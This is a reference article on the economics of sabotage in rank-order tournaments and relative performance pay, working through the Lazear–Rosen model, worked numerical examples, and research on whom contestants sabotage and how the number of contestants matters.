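# Sabotage in rank-order tournaments and relative performance evaluation

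## What a tournament is and what counts as sabotage

A rank-order tournament is a contest that pays fixed prizes by order of finish, whatever the margin of victory. An Olympic final is a tournament, and the competition among a firm's vice-presidents for the presidency is roughly one too. Tournaments are a form of relative performance evaluation, which covers any reward that rises with one's own measured performance and falls with that of others, such as a grade based on percentile or a bonus for beating the office average. Economists began to analyse such schemes as employment contracts around 1980, at first to explain why firms use them and how hard people work under them. They soon noticed that a contestant can get ahead of a rival either by doing better work or by making the rival's work come out worse. They call it sabotage when someone goes to trouble or expense to do the latter.

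How much this should worry an employer depends partly on the benefits of ranking people, since an employer with an equally good alternative could stop ranking them.

### Why an employer would pay by rank

An employer who could easily observe effort would pay for it directly and not need prizes. When effort is hard to observe, a flat wage encourages shirking, and the usual remedy is to pay a piece rate, a fixed amount per unit of output. But a piece rate requires measuring how much each worker produces. Lazear and Rosen (1981), in *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts*, point out that a tournament requires only a ranking, which is often easier to get. A board may be able to tell which of two managers did better without being able to put a figure on what either contributed. Lazear and Rosen use this to explain why salesmen typically earn piece rates while executives compete for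 promotion. Tournaments also help explain why a vice-president's salary may triple on the day of promotion to president, although their skills have not tripled. If the president's salary is a prize, it need not match what the president produces, because its purpose is to motivate the people still competing for it.

Ranking also removes luck that affects everyone equally, such as a recession that lowers every salesman's figures or a supervisor who marks the whole team harshly. Suppose that each worker's measured output is the sum of effort, a shock common to all workers, and private luck. Under a piece rate, a worker's pay varies with the common shock and his own luck. Comparing two workers cancels the common shock but adds the rival's private luck. The relevant variance is therefore the common variance plus one private variance for the piece rate, and two private variances for the contest,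 so the contest is less noisy when the common shock varies more than private luck does. This matters only to risk-averse workers, who would give up some average pay for a steadier income.

Green and Stokey (1983), in *A Comparison of Tournaments and Contracts*, similarly compare competing against someone to facing a standard that is itself random. Such a standard is useful if it moves with the worker's own luck, but otherwise it adds noise. They prove that with risk-averse workers and no common shock, the best individual contracts beat the best tournament, and that the ranking reverses once the common shock varies enough. With enough contestants, an employer who cannot see the common shock can do as well with a tournament as one who sees it and writes individual contracts.

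Nalebuff and Stiglitz (1983), in *Prizes and incentives*, add that relative schemes adjust automatically to the difficulty of the task. A teacher who does not know how hard an exam will be cannot sensibly fix the mark for an A in advance, but can give As to the top tenth of the class. All of these are arguments about information. Holmström (1982), in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, concluded that competition among workers has merit only as a way of extracting information, and that "competition per se is worthless". If he is right, the case for ranking is weaker where the employer can measure output well and little of the luck affecting workers' output is shared.

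### The two-player model

Most later work on sabotage in tournaments starts from the model that Lazear and Rosen built, so it is worth going through slowly. Two identical workers, j and k, each choose a level of effort μ. (In the original, μ is an investment in skill early in a career; later writers mostly read it as effort.) Output is effort plus luck:

q = μ + ε

The two draws of luck are independent, and each has a mean of zero. The worker with the higher output receives W₁ and the other receives W₂. The difference, W₁ − W₂, is the prize spread. Effort costs the worker C(μ), and each additional unit of effort costs more than the last.

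Worker j wins if his lead in effort exceeds the difference in luck, ε of k minus ε of j. Write G for the cumulative distribution of that difference and g for its density. Then j's chance of winning is G(μⱼ − μₖ), and one more unit of effort raises it by approximately g(μⱼ − μₖ). He adds effort until the last unit costs as much as it brings in:

(W₁ − W₂) × g(μⱼ − μₖ) = C′(μⱼ)

Worker k faces the mirror image of this condition. Since the two are identical, the natural equilibrium has them choosing the same effort, the lead is zero, and the condition becomes

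(W₁ − W₂) × g(0) = C′(μ)

The term g(0) is the density of the difference in luck at zero, which measures how likely the two draws are to be nearly equal. An extra unit of effort changes the result only in such near-ties. In equilibrium each worker wins half the time and luck alone decides the winner, but either worker would lower his odds by working less. A larger spread between the prizes raises effort, while their overall level affects only whether anyone enters.

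Suppose a unit of output is worth $100 to the firm, μ units of effort cost the worker 2.5 × μ² dollars, and each worker's luck is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10 units. Then g(0) is about 0.028, so one more unit of effort adds about 2.8 percentage points to the worker's chance of winning. With a prize spread of $3,545, those points are worth $100 to the worker, the same as the unit is worth to the firm. Each worker therefore supplies 20 units of effort at a cost of $1,000.

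That match between private and social return makes the tournament efficient. Firms compete for workers until the prizes use up expected revenue, so the average prize equals the value V of a unit times μ. A worker's expected gain is then Vμ − C(μ), and firms attract workers by choosing the prize spread that maximizes it, which happens where C′(μ) = V. A piece rate produces the same μ, because competition pushes the rate up to V and the worker chooses μ so that C′(μ) equals the rate. In the example, the prizes are $3,772 and $228, the average is $2,000, and each worker expects to net $1,000, the same as at a piece rate of $100 a unit. Lazear and Rosen note that a bonus for beating an absolute standard (a fixed level of output, whatever others achieve) can do equally well. These results assume risk-neutral workers, who care only about average pay. When workers are risk-averse, the schemes are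 no longer equivalent, and in Lazear and Rosen's examples either tournaments or piece rates can be better.

If a tournament is no better at eliciting effort than a piece rate, any harm that only the tournament encourages has to be weighed against its savings on measurement and its protection from luck that affects all contestants.

The model also needs a fair amount of luck. More luck lowers g(0) because, as Lazear and Rosen (1979) explain in the working-paper version, a given effort then changes the odds less, so the firm has to widen the spread. If the standard deviation in the example falls from 10 to 1, the efficient spread shrinks to about $354, with prizes of $2,177 and $1,823. A worker who does nothing now loses for certain but collects $1,823 with no effort cost, compared with an expected $1,000 from working. "Why work at all?", as Nalebuff and Stiglitz put it. Both workers reason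 this way, so the supposed equilibrium fails. With the original amount of luck, idling would bring in only about $500, so working is the better choice. *Tournament Rewards and Heavy Tails* (Drugov and Ryvkin, 2018) gives general conditions under which a symmetric equilibrium exists. Luck must be sufficiently dispersed relative to the size and curvature of effort costs, though the shape of its distribution matters little. The equilibrium may also fail when there are many players.

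### From effort to sabotage

Lazear and Rosen's workers choose only how much to produce. But because the prize depends only on who is ahead, a contestant could also gain by reducing the other's output. Nalebuff and Stiglitz note in their concluding remarks that a competitive scheme gives no incentive to cooperate and even rewards "destructive activity" that hurts a rival more than oneself. In their survey *Sabotage in Contests*, Chowdhury and Gürtler (2015) credit Dye (1984), in *The Trouble with Tournaments*, and Lazear (1989), in *Pay Equality and Industrial Politics*, as the first economists to take such behaviour into account, though Nalebuff and Stiglitz's remark came a year before Dye's article. Lazear made sabotage the centre of his analysis and concluded that some narrowing of pay differences is efficient.

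Sabotage here means a costly action that a contestant takes to improve his or her own standing by lowering a rival's measured performance. The cost may be time and effort, the trouble of concealment, or the risk of punishment. This definition changes Lazear's, which covers "any (costly) actions that one worker takes that adversely affect the output" of a colleague, in two ways. First, it adds a motive, following Chowdhury and Gürtler, for whom the saboteur expects a material benefit from the damage. Without a motive, the definition would include a worker who struggles in with influenza and infects a colleague. Second, it replaces output with measured performance, on which the prize depends. It therefore includes persuading a manager to mark down a rival's good report, even though the report itself is unchanged. An older usage in labour relations referred to workers deliberately working slowly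 in response to low wages, which harmed the employer.

In satin bowerbirds, one of the survey's examples, females judge males by their decorated bowers, and males often destroy the bowers of other males. Measurement matters here because the victim is as healthy as before but has lost what females judge him by.

Motive also distinguishes sabotage from two similar kinds of harm. People punish others for breaking a norm or behaving unfairly, often without expecting to gain. Some also destroy other people's money in laboratory games for no profit, apparently because they enjoy it or resent the other's good fortune. Sabotage is harder to distinguish from punishment when the powerful set the norms. Chowdhury and Gürtler, for example, count the Burmese junta's house arrest of Aung San Suu Kyi, whose party won 59% of the vote in 1990, as sabotage disguised as punishment. Observers often see only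 the damage and have to infer the motive from whether the damage increases with the prize.

Risk-taking differs from sabotage because it does not change a rival's output. Nalebuff and Stiglitz show that tournaments encourage risk-taking, and a contestant who gambles on an untried method may finish first or last. Cheating can overlap with sabotage, but it is defined by whether an act breaks the rules rather than by whose performance the act changes.

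### Hard cases

Doping is cheating but not sabotage. A sprinter who takes a banned drug runs faster, and the other runners' times don't change. They may lose places, as they would to a rival who improved through honest training. A stable that sedated a rival's horse would be committing sabotage. Sonny Liston was alleged to have had an irritant on his gloves when he fought Muhammad Ali (then Cassius Clay) for the heavyweight title. This has never been established, but if true, it was both cheating and sabotage, because the substance worked by blinding his opponent.

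Refusing to help a colleague is harder to classify. Chowdhury and Gürtler treat sabotage as the opposite of help, and one of their leading examples is Microsoft, where employees who were ranked against each other under a former system withheld information so that colleagues would not get ahead. Yet refusing help usually saves effort, so it does not meet the requirement that sabotage be a costly action. Whether a refusal counts depends largely on what the job requires. An engineer who hides a fault she is required to report takes a risk in order to do damage, which is sabotage on any sensible reading, while one who declines to give up an evening to explain her code is merely ungenerous. Because the same incentive drives both, economists treat a fall in helping as evidence about sabotage, but the evidence is indirect.

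The definition of sabotage is hard to apply in football because defending is part of the performance. A footballer who pulls back an opponent who is through on goal, and accepts a booking for it, lowers the other side's expected score, which fits the definition exactly. But a clean tackle fits it nearly as well, since it also takes effort and stops a goal. In a sprint, the runners keep to their lanes, so it is easy to distinguish one's own performance from a rival's. In football, drawing that distinction also requires a view of what the contest is supposed to reward. The rules are the obvious guide to that, but not an infallible one, because sabotage can be legal.

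Exposing a rival's lie meets the definition of sabotage if the motive is to win, since it takes effort and lowers the rival's standing with the judges. But it also makes the judges' measure of the rival more accurate, so the usual objection to sabotage, that it wastes effort and destroys or conceals good work, does not apply. It seems best to say that such cases fit the definition of sabotage but are not harmful. Truthful negative advertising raises the same difficulty. Chowdhury and Gürtler give the example of Progresso's advertisements pointing out that its competitor Campbell's sold 95 soups containing monosodium glutamate, after which Campbell's soup sales in the United States fell by 4 to 5%. Whether the advertisements informed shoppers or merely alarmed them depends on whether the monosodium glutamate was a good reason to avoid the soup.

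Winning a customer with a better product is productive effort, not sabotage, even though the rival loses a sale. The contest is meant to encourage such effort. By contrast, John H. Patterson, who owned the National Cash Register Company in the 1890s, employed men to follow competitors' salesmen from shop to shop and persuade the shopkeepers to cancel the orders they had just placed. These men did not have to promote Patterson's own machines.

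## Why ranking rewards harm to rivals

When only the order of finish counts, a contestant gains as much from lowering a rival's output by one unit as from producing one more unit himself. That does not yet make sabotage worthwhile. A contestant who cares about the prize and what it costs him to win it will sabotage a rival if all of the following hold:

- his reward depends on how he stands relative to the rival;
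- he has some means of lowering the rival's measured output;
- the first bit of damage gains him more than it costs, counting the expected penalty and his own conscience as costs;
- the outcome is still open;
- the contestants cannot bind each other to restraint.

Employees can have an incentive to sabotage rivals even when they bear them no malice. In *Sabotage in Promotion Tournaments*, Chen (2003) argues that this incentive arises because promotions generally depend on relative performance and the winner takes everything.

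### Sabotage in the two-player model

Lazear extended the two-player tournament by letting each worker choose how much to damage the other as well as how hard to work. In the simple version that Amegashie (2013) sets out in *Sabotage in Contests: An Overview*, worker j's output is his own effort, minus the sabotage s that worker k directs at him, plus luck:

qⱼ = μⱼ − sₖ + εⱼ

Worker k's output has the same form, so j's chance of winning is

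G((μⱼ + sⱼ) − (μₖ + sₖ))

Effort and sabotage enter this expression in the same way. A unit of either one moves j ahead by one unit, and when the workers are level it raises his chance of winning by about g(0). If effort and sabotage have separate costs, he adds to each until its last unit costs as much as it brings in:

(W₁ − W₂) × g(0) = marginal cost of effort = marginal cost of sabotage

He does less sabotage than work only if sabotage is the more expensive way of getting ahead.

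Suppose, for illustration, that effort μ costs μ²/2 and sabotage s costs 4 × s²/2, four times as much as the same amount of effort. With a prize spread of 10 and g(0) of 0.1, one more unit of either is worth 1 to the worker. The marginal cost of effort is μ, so he supplies 1 unit, and the marginal cost of sabotage is 4s, so he supplies 0.25 units. Each worker's expected output is therefore 1 − 0.25 = 0.75, and each still wins half the time because the damage on the two sides cancels out.

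Sabotage reduces the net gain from work by a larger proportion than it reduces output. Suppose a unit of output is worth 1 to the employer. If sabotage were impossible, the efficient spread would be 10, and each worker would produce 1 at a cost of 0.5, for a net gain of 0.5. With sabotage, each worker produces 0.75 at a cost of 0.625, for a net gain of 0.125. Output is a quarter lower, while the net gain is three quarters lower.

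This is the reasoning behind Lazear's conclusion that some pay compression, deliberately narrowing the prize spread, is efficient. But compressed pay is only weak evidence that a firm fears sabotage. *Adverse Selection and Pay Equality* (Stewart 1995) shows that firms may also offer narrow spreads because they cannot tell able workers from less able ones when hiring, even if sabotage is impossible.

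### When a premise fails

Workers earn nothing by harming a colleague if their pay does not depend on relative standing. This is true of both piece rates and flat salaries, but a salary that ignores performance also removes the reason to work, as Stewart notes in summarizing Lazear's model. Removing the prize also does not always remove the reward for sabotage, because some people care about rank for its own sake.

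Chowdhury and Gürtler describe an intermediate case, a model by Beviá and Corchón (2006) in which players divide their joint output according to their relative contributions. A saboteur gets a larger share of a smaller total. If shares are exactly proportional to contributions, the two effects cancel, because each player receives what he produced. Sabotage can benefit the saboteur only if shares respond more than proportionally to differences in contribution.

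If workers cannot affect a rival's output, the model reduces to the original one, in which they choose only effort. Office workers tend to have the means to do so, because they share equipment and information. Amegashie repeats a story told by John Dvorak, an editor at *PC Magazine*, about a friend who won a promotion after breaking into his office's messaging system, reading everyone's memos, sabotaging the shared software and altering appointment calendars. The story was retold several times before it reached the literature and is not evidence of how common such conduct is, but it shows how much damage shared systems make possible.

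The cost premise is about the first unit of sabotage. In the example, that unit takes almost nothing from the worker, so a little sabotage is always worthwhile. If each unit instead adds 3 percentage points to the chance of getting caught, and the penalty for getting caught is 20, each unit carries an expected penalty of 0.6 and sabotage falls from 0.25 to 0.1. At 5 percentage points, the expected penalty reaches 1, which equals the gain from a unit of damage, and sabotage stops. Guilt equivalent to a loss of 1 per unit would have the same effect. But a bigger prize may require a stronger deterrent. If the spread doubles to 20, a unit of damage is worth 2, and the worker goes back to 0.25 units of sabotage despite the expected penalty of 1.

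Penalties for sabotage can be informal. *Sabotage in Asymmetric Contests* (Harbring, Irlenbusch and colleagues, 2004) found that participants in laboratory contests sabotaged less when the victim learned who had done it. Amegashie suggests that being exposed is a social penalty for sabotage. Fear of retaliation could also explain the result.

Sabotage is also worthwhile only if it might change the result. If worker j starts 8 units ahead and luck is normally distributed, a g(0) of 0.1 implies a standard deviation of about 4 units for the difference in luck, so the other worker needs that difference to be about two standard deviations in their favor to catch up. This makes a near-tie unlikely, so a unit of damage is worth only about 0.13, and both workers cut their sabotage from 0.25 to about 0.03. The leader cuts back as much as the straggler because a unit of damage is equally unlikely to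 decide the contest for either. Chowdhury and Gürtler point out that sabotage no longer makes sense once everyone knows who will win.

The remaining premise concerns agreements not to sabotage. Both workers in the example would be better off if neither sabotaged, since each would save 0.125 and still win half the time. But if only one holds back, the other can raise his chance of winning by 2.5 percentage points with 0.25 units of sabotage. That is worth 0.25 to him and costs him 0.125, while his victim loses 0.25. The payoffs below are relative to the case where both hold back, with effort fixed at 1.

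| | Rival holds back | Rival sabotages |
|---|---|---|
| Worker holds back | 0 | −0.25 |
| Worker sabotages | +0.125 | −0.125 |

The worker gains 0.125 by sabotaging, whatever the rival does. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side's best choice leaves both worse off than if both held back. A promise not to sabotage does little to prevent it unless someone can enforce the promise.

Repeated contests can substitute for enforcement. If each worker threatens to sabotage in every later contest after a single offence, an offender gains 0.125 once and then loses 0.125 in each later contest. Restraint is worthwhile if, after each contest, the chance of another is at least one half. This assumes that a victim can tell that a rival has harmed him, which is doubtful here because luck moves each worker's output by nearly 3 units in a typical contest, while the sabotage reduces it by only 0.25.

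Letting contestants make binding agreements could also hurt the employer. Effort costs each worker 0.5 and, like sabotage, leaves the odds even when both supply it, so workers who could agree to stop sabotaging each other would also agree to stop working. The employer needs them to cooperate in avoiding sabotage while still competing on output, and it isn't obvious how to encourage one without the other.

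Vandegrift and Yavas (2010), in *An Experimental Test of Sabotage in Tournaments*, compared participants who faced the same competitor over a series of tournaments with participants who faced a new one each time. Those in constant pairs chose sabotage less often, as one would expect if they had learned to leave each other alone, but they did not necessarily do less damage in total. They also performed worse, which Vandegrift and Yavas attribute to weak performance by the low-ability participants rather than to an agreement to limit effort.

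### The same incentive without prizes

Sabotage does not depend on there being a winner. Suppose that a worker with one rival receives

a + b × (own output − γ × rival's output)

where a is a fixed salary, b is the rate of pay for his own output, and γ says how heavily the rival's output counts against him. A unit of his own output earns him b. A unit of damage to the rival earns him bγ, or γ times as much. If b is 1, γ is 0.8 and the costs are those of the earlier example, he supplies 1 unit of effort and 0.2 units of sabotage, although nobody has won or lost anything.

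The contract includes the rival's output because it helps to remove shared luck. Gibbons (1996), in *Incentives and Careers in Organizations*, reports Holmström's result that when managers are risk-averse, the efficient contract of this kind deducts pay for others' performance, but at a lower rate than it adds pay for the manager's own, so γ lies between 0 and 1. The deduction should be small when little of the luck is shared and close to the full rate when most of it is.

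With two workers, pay is least risky when γ equals the variance of the common shock divided by the sum of the common and private variances. If the common variance is four times the private one, this γ is 0.8. Relative pay therefore rewards harm most when it is most useful as insurance. An employer who worries about sabotage would set γ lower and leave workers more exposed to the common shock.

Unlike a tournament, linear pay rewards sabotage even when the outcome is no longer in doubt. A worker who is far ahead of his rival still earns bγ for each further unit of damage, so a large lead gives neither of them a reason to stop.

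Gibbons warns of a second way to exploit such schemes. Managers who have a say in whom they are compared with will prefer a group they can beat to one that offers high returns. This raises their relative standing without any productive effort, but it is not sabotage because it harms no rival.

The formula also shows how a team bonus can make help worthwhile. A worker who helps adds to the rival's output, so without a bonus each unit of help lowers his pay by bγ, in addition to the effort it takes. With a team bonus of t for every unit that either worker produces, a unit of damage earns him bγ − t. If t is larger than bγ, damage lowers his pay and help raises it. *Helping under a Combination of Team and Tournament Incentives* (Danilov, Irlenbusch and Harbring, 2019) studies tournaments that combine prizes with a team bonus.

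### What sabotage costs

Two of the losses appear in the two-player example, where each worker spends 0.125 on harming the other and loses 0.25 units of output to the other's sabotage. People who expect sabotage may also spend money defending themselves. Chowdhury and Gürtler cite a 2005 survey in which American firms devoted 8 to 24% of their computing budgets to data security, though much of that presumably protected them from ordinary thieves. Outsiders may lose as well. If a firm racing to invent something damages a competitor's research, the public loses any benefits that research would have had beyond the competitor's profits.

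The literature also describes a discouragement effect, in which workers who expect sabotage put in less productive effort. The effect does not always occur. In the worked example, each worker supplies 1 unit of effort whether or not the other can harm him. He expects to lose 0.25 units to sabotage, but his next unit of effort improves his odds of winning as much as it would otherwise, so he has no reason to work less.

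In Amegashie's model, effort falls because effort and sabotage share a single rising cost, C(μ + s), as they would if both took time from the same working day. The worker chooses a total equal to the effort he would have supplied without sabotage, so each unit of sabotage replaces a unit of work. The model determines only this total, not how he divides it. The lost effort is not quite discouragement, since he works less because he is busy harming his rival and would do so even if he expected no harm himself.

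Discouragement in the strict sense arises when sabotage makes effort less productive. Suppose s is now the share of a worker's output that his rival destroys, as when someone corrupts a fifth of a colleague's files. A unit of effort then adds only 1 − s units to measured output, so the worker supplies 1 − s units of effort instead of 1. Sabotage is also worth less when the rival has produced less to destroy. With the same costs and prizes as before, each worker supplies 0.8 units of effort and destroys 0.2 of the other's output, leaving each with an output of 0.64. Some economists instead model sabotage as raising the rival's cost of working, which discourages effort in a similar way.

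| Kind of sabotage | Effort | Sabotage | Output | Cost of effort and sabotage | Output minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None possible | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Destroys a fixed amount | 1 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.625 | 0.125 |
| Destroys a share of output | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.64 | 0.4 | 0.24 |

All figures are per worker. The lower two rows show that whether effort falls depends on how the sabotage works. They can't be used to judge which kind of sabotage is worse, because a unit of sabotage means something different in each.

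### Where the result changes

In the basic model a larger prize spread brings more sabotage, but Chen found a special case in which it does not. Amegashie attributes the result to a linearity assumption, and Chowdhury and Gürtler likewise regard its conditions as very restrictive. A similar result can arise if effort and sabotage share a single cost, each unit of effort always adds one unit to output, and successive units of sabotage do less and less damage. A worker will then sabotage until the next unit would destroy exactly one unit of the rival's output, and put everything beyond that into effort. A bigger prize makes him do more in total but does not change the point at which he switches to effort, so all of the increase goes into effort. If effort also has diminishing returns, that point moves with the prize and the result disappears.

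In a two-stage contest that Amegashie analysed in 2012, contestants do not sabotage while the prize is below a certain size, and effort rises with the prize. Above that size, effort stays constant and a larger prize produces only more sabotage. An employer who has seen bigger prizes increase effort would therefore be wrong to assume that further increases will do the same.

Sometimes a contestant does better by helping a rival. *Helping and Sabotaging in Tournaments* (Kräkel, 2005) is an early treatment of such a case, in a model where contestants choose between help and harm before they compete. Chowdhury and Gürtler describe two later ones. In a knockout with four players, the ablest may help the weaker player in the other semifinal, who would be easier to beat in the final. In a contest with several rounds, players who fear sabotage may help others early on, or even damage their own performance,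 because a lead would make them a target later. In both cases the helper still wants to win, but the rival's immediate output is no longer the only obstacle. This usually requires more than two contestants or more than one round.

The welfare argument changes most when the effort itself is wasteful. Economists call it rent-seeking when people spend resources competing for something that already exists, such as a government licence, without producing anything. Welfare then depends only on the resources spent. Chowdhury and Gürtler argue that sabotage can be beneficial in such contests if it discourages people from competing. They give the example of an employee who spends his time courting the boss in the hope of promotion. If his colleagues' sabotage makes him stop, the firm loses nothing of value.

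But sabotage also has a cost, which the savings have to exceed. In the table, sabotage that destroys a share of what the rival's effort achieves lowers total spending from 0.5 to 0.4 per contestant, which would be a gain if the effort were worthless. Sabotage that destroys a fixed amount raises spending to 0.625, because it adds a second kind of waste without reducing the first. Konrad (2000), in *Sabotage in Rent-Seeking Contests*, found that the possibility of sabotage may increase both lobbying effort and the fraction of the prize's value that contestants use up competing for it. Some lobbying also gives the deciding official useful information, so sabotage that silences a well-informed lobbyist would do harm even if it saved money.

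## Which rivals are sabotaged, and how the number of contestants matters

A saboteur with two or more rivals must choose how to distribute his sabotage among them. The choice resembles the one in a truel, a duel among three people that Martin Shubik analysed in 1954. Suppose the three hit their mark 70%, 60% and 50% of the time, and all fire at once. Each would rather face the weaker shot if the fight continues, so each aims at the more dangerous of his two opponents. Both of the others fire at the best shot, so his chance of surviving the first volley is 0.4 × 0.5, or 20%. The middle one has a 30% chance, and nobody aims at the worst. The worst shot may therefore have the best chance of surviving, as Münster (2006) notes in *Selection Tournaments, Sabotage, and Participation*.

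### Why the strongest rival is the usual target

Münster applied the same idea to promotion tournaments with at least three contestants who know each other's abilities. Output works as in the two-player model, but several rivals can now reduce it, and only the contestant with the highest output wins the prize. Münster proves that if one rival has a higher expected output than another, everyone else sabotages that rival more, unless they sabotage neither. Expected output already accounts for everyone's sabotage, so the preferred target is the rival who remains ahead despite it.

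To see why, take a contestant i who can harm either a strong rival j or a weaker rival k. Harming j helps i only if it moves him past j and he also beats k, since there is no prize for second place. For a given amount of luck on i's side, the gain from destroying a unit of j's output is therefore proportional to

f(lead over j) × F(lead over k)

Here F is the probability that i beats a rival, given his expected lead over that rival, and f is the amount by which a slightly larger lead raises that probability. The gain from destroying a unit of k's output is proportional to

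f(lead over k) × F(lead over j)

Since i is more likely to beat k than to beat j, F(lead over k) is the larger of the two probabilities, which favours harming j. Harming the weaker rival, k, is often pointless because the stronger one, j, would have won anyway. The f terms can favour harming k instead, because a small change in the lead may matter more against k. Münster therefore assumes that f divided by F falls as the lead grows, which guarantees that harming j is worth more. Most commonly studied distributions have this property, called log-concavity.

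The size of the difference is easiest to see in the logit form, which results if luck follows a Gumbel distribution (a bell-shaped curve with a longer tail on the right). With expected outputs q, contestant i wins with probability

pᵢ = exp(qᵢ) / (sum of exp(q) over all contestants)

A small reduction in rival j's output then raises i's chance of winning in proportion to pᵢ × pⱼ, while an equal increase in i's own output raises it in proportion to pᵢ × (1 − pᵢ). Suppose Anna, Ben and Clara have win chances of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Each row of the table shows one contestant's gain per unit.

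| | Harming Anna | Harming Ben | Harming Clara | Own effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna (0.5) | – | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Ben (0.3) | 0.15 | – | 0.06 | 0.21 |
| Clara (0.2) | 0.10 | 0.06 | – | 0.16 |

Ben gains 2.5 times as much from harming Anna as from harming Clara. The return to his own effort, 0.21, is the sum of these two gains, because producing one more unit improves his position against both rivals.

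Anna is the best target for both of the others, but she also has the most to gain from sabotage, because someone who seldom wins gains little from weakening a single rival. Riedl, Grad and Lettl (2024), in *Competition and Collaboration in Crowdsourcing Communities*, reach a similar conclusion in a model of design contests whose entrants score each other's work. A score of zero hurts a good entry more than a poor one, so good entries are the better targets. Since skilled designers also gain more from a given act of sabotage, the model predicts that they sabotage the most and mainly target each other.

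How much of their sabotage contestants aim at the favourite depends on their costs. If harming each rival has its own quadratic cost, Ben directs about 2.5 times as much sabotage at Anna as at Clara. If his cost depends only on his total sabotage, he directs all of it at Anna as long as she is more likely to win than Clara. When all contestants choose their targets this way, their chances of winning move closer together. But if one contestant is far better than the rest, the others may all direct their sabotage at her and still leave her the favourite.

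The theory is less precise about who sabotages whom. Münster shows that when damage is proportional to sabotage and a contestant's costs depend only on their total sabotage, equilibrium determines how much sabotage each contestant inflicts and suffers in total, but not how it is divided among rivals. Evidence that one colleague did not sabotage the favourite would therefore not contradict the theory.

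### When another rival is the better target

Chen found that contestants need not sabotage the strongest rival most. Münster's result assumes that the damage each saboteur does is independent of what the others do, whereas Chen assumes that further sabotage does less damage to someone who has already suffered a lot of it. Suppose that total damage is the square root of the total sabotage a contestant receives, and that Anna has received 4 units and Ben 1. A little more sabotage would reduce Anna's output at a rate of 0.25 per unit of sabotage, or Ben's at a rate of 0.5. With the win chances in the table, Clara gains 0.10 × 0.25 = 0.025 per unit from sabotaging Anna and 0.06 × 0.5 = 0.03 from sabotaging Ben, so she gains more by sabotaging Ben.

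Who gets sabotaged also depends on how good contestants are at sabotage. Amegashie credits both Chen and Münster with finding that the ablest contestant suffers the most. According to Münster, the two models agree on this if everyone is equally good at sabotage. Otherwise, Chen's contestants direct more sabotage at rivals whose productive ability is high relative to their ability to sabotage. A plausible reason is that effort and sabotage share a single cost function in Chen's model. A talented engineer who is even better at undermining colleagues will spend more of his time undermining them, which makes his own output less of a threat.

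Some people are also easier to harm than others. Münster calls them "easy victims" and gives the example of new employees, who depend on colleagues for information about the job. In the table, Ben gains 0.15 from destroying a unit of Anna's output and 0.06 from destroying a unit of Clara's. If Clara is new and the same sabotage destroys three times as much of her output, harming her is worth 0.18, and she becomes the better target despite being the least likely to win. Münster suggests that this could help explain why some psychological studies describe victims of workplace bullying as unusually conscientious and achievement-oriented, while others describe them as unassertive and poor at handling conflict. But bullies may have motives other than promotion, and psychologists often explain the bullying of high achievers by group norms.

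The best target also depends on which places earn a prize. Chowdhury and Gürtler describe a model by Yumoto (2003) in which everyone except the last-placed contestant wins. A contestant then needs to beat only one other person, so he does best to sabotage a weak rival. In contests with several rounds, players may likewise sabotage weak rivals early to eliminate them.

With only two contestants, neither can choose whom to sabotage, but one may still be sabotaged more than the other. Chowdhury and Gürtler report a model by Deutscher and colleagues (2013) in which the abler player is sabotaged more, because the weaker one gains less from productive effort and turns to sabotage instead. But Liu, Lu and colleagues, in *Contests with multiplicative sabotage effect*, find that the more productive of two players does not necessarily face more attacks.

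A contestant may even want to harm someone he is not yet competing against. Chen's example is Mario Cuomo, a governor of New York who was for many years a leading contender for the US presidency. Chen thinks he faded because too many people saw him as a potential rival. *Sabotaging Potential Rivals* (Amegashie and Runkel, 2005) analyses this incentive in the four-player knockout mentioned earlier. In each match the player who exerts more effort wins, and both bear the cost of their effort. Before the semi-finals, any player can pay to help the weaker player in the other semi-final, which the paper treats as indirect sabotage of the stronger one.

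Suppose players 1, 2, 3 and 4 value winning at 40, 30, 20 and 10. In a match of this kind, the player with the higher valuation expects to net the difference between the two valuations. Player 1 therefore expects 10 from a final against player 2 but 30 from a final against player 4. If player 1 meets player 3 in one semi-final and player 2 meets player 4 in the other, player 1 spends 2.5 on helping player 4. Player 4, who would otherwise almost certainly lose, now beats player 2 about 71% of the time, and player 1's expected payoff rises from 10 to about 14.6. Nobody else sabotages. This result depends partly on the help not carrying over to the final, because player 1 would have less reason to help if it also made player 4 stronger there.

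The outcome changes if players 1 and 2 meet in one semi-final and players 3 and 4 in the other. Player 1 would still rather face player 4 than player 3 in the final, but so would player 2. Helping player 4 would make a place in the final more valuable to players 1 and 2 by the same amount. Player 2 would then fight harder for it, and player 1's expected gain would stay at 10, so nobody engages in sabotage.

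### Dilution

Player 1 abstains because his current opponent would benefit just as much from the sabotage. The same problem arises whenever there are bystanders. If Ben destroys a small amount of Anna's output, her chance of winning falls at a rate of 0.25 per unit. Ben's chance rises at a rate of 0.15 and Clara's at 0.10, although Clara takes no part in the sabotage. Konrad concludes from this externality that sabotage is a "small number" phenomenon, meaning that it should matter mainly in contests with few participants. Dilution means that the return to harming one rival falls as the number of contestants grows.

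With n equally strong contestants, each wins with probability 1/n. In the logit form, a unit of a contestant's own effort is then worth (n − 1)/n², and a unit of harm to one rival is worth 1/n², or 1/(n − 1) times as much. Harm and effort are equally valuable with two contestants, but with eleven, harm is worth only a tenth as much. Münster obtains the same ratio for other distributions of luck when everyone has an equal chance of winning.

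Adding contestants also reduces the return to effort if the prize stays the same. In the logit form, the return falls from 0.25 with two contestants to 0.09 with ten. Effort and sabotage may therefore both decline simply because each person is less likely to win. To isolate dilution, suppose the employer raises the prize as the contest grows, so that one more unit of effort is always worth 1 to a contestant.

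Whether dilution reduces total sabotage depends on how the costs work. The derivation below is original to this reference, not a published result. It uses the costs from the earlier two-player example, μ²/2 for effort and 4 × s²/2 for sabotage. Each contestant supplies 1 unit of effort regardless of the number of rivals, and a unit of harm to one rival is worth 1/(n − 1).

If the cost depends on the sum S of a contestant's sabotage over all rivals, he stops where 4S = 1/(n − 1), which gives

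S = 0.25/(n − 1)

A contestant's total sabotage falls as the number of contestants rises. This would happen if sabotage mainly took up his time, since he can't spend the same hour harming two colleagues separately.

If harming each rival instead has its own quadratic cost, he stops where 4s = 1/(n − 1) for each of them. He does less to each rival as their number grows, but there are n − 1 of them, so his total stays at

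(n − 1) × 0.25/(n − 1) = 0.25

This could happen if saboteurs were deterred mainly by the risk that a victim notices, and each victim noticed only harm to her own work. Doing a little harm to each of ten people would then be safer than doing a lot of harm to one.

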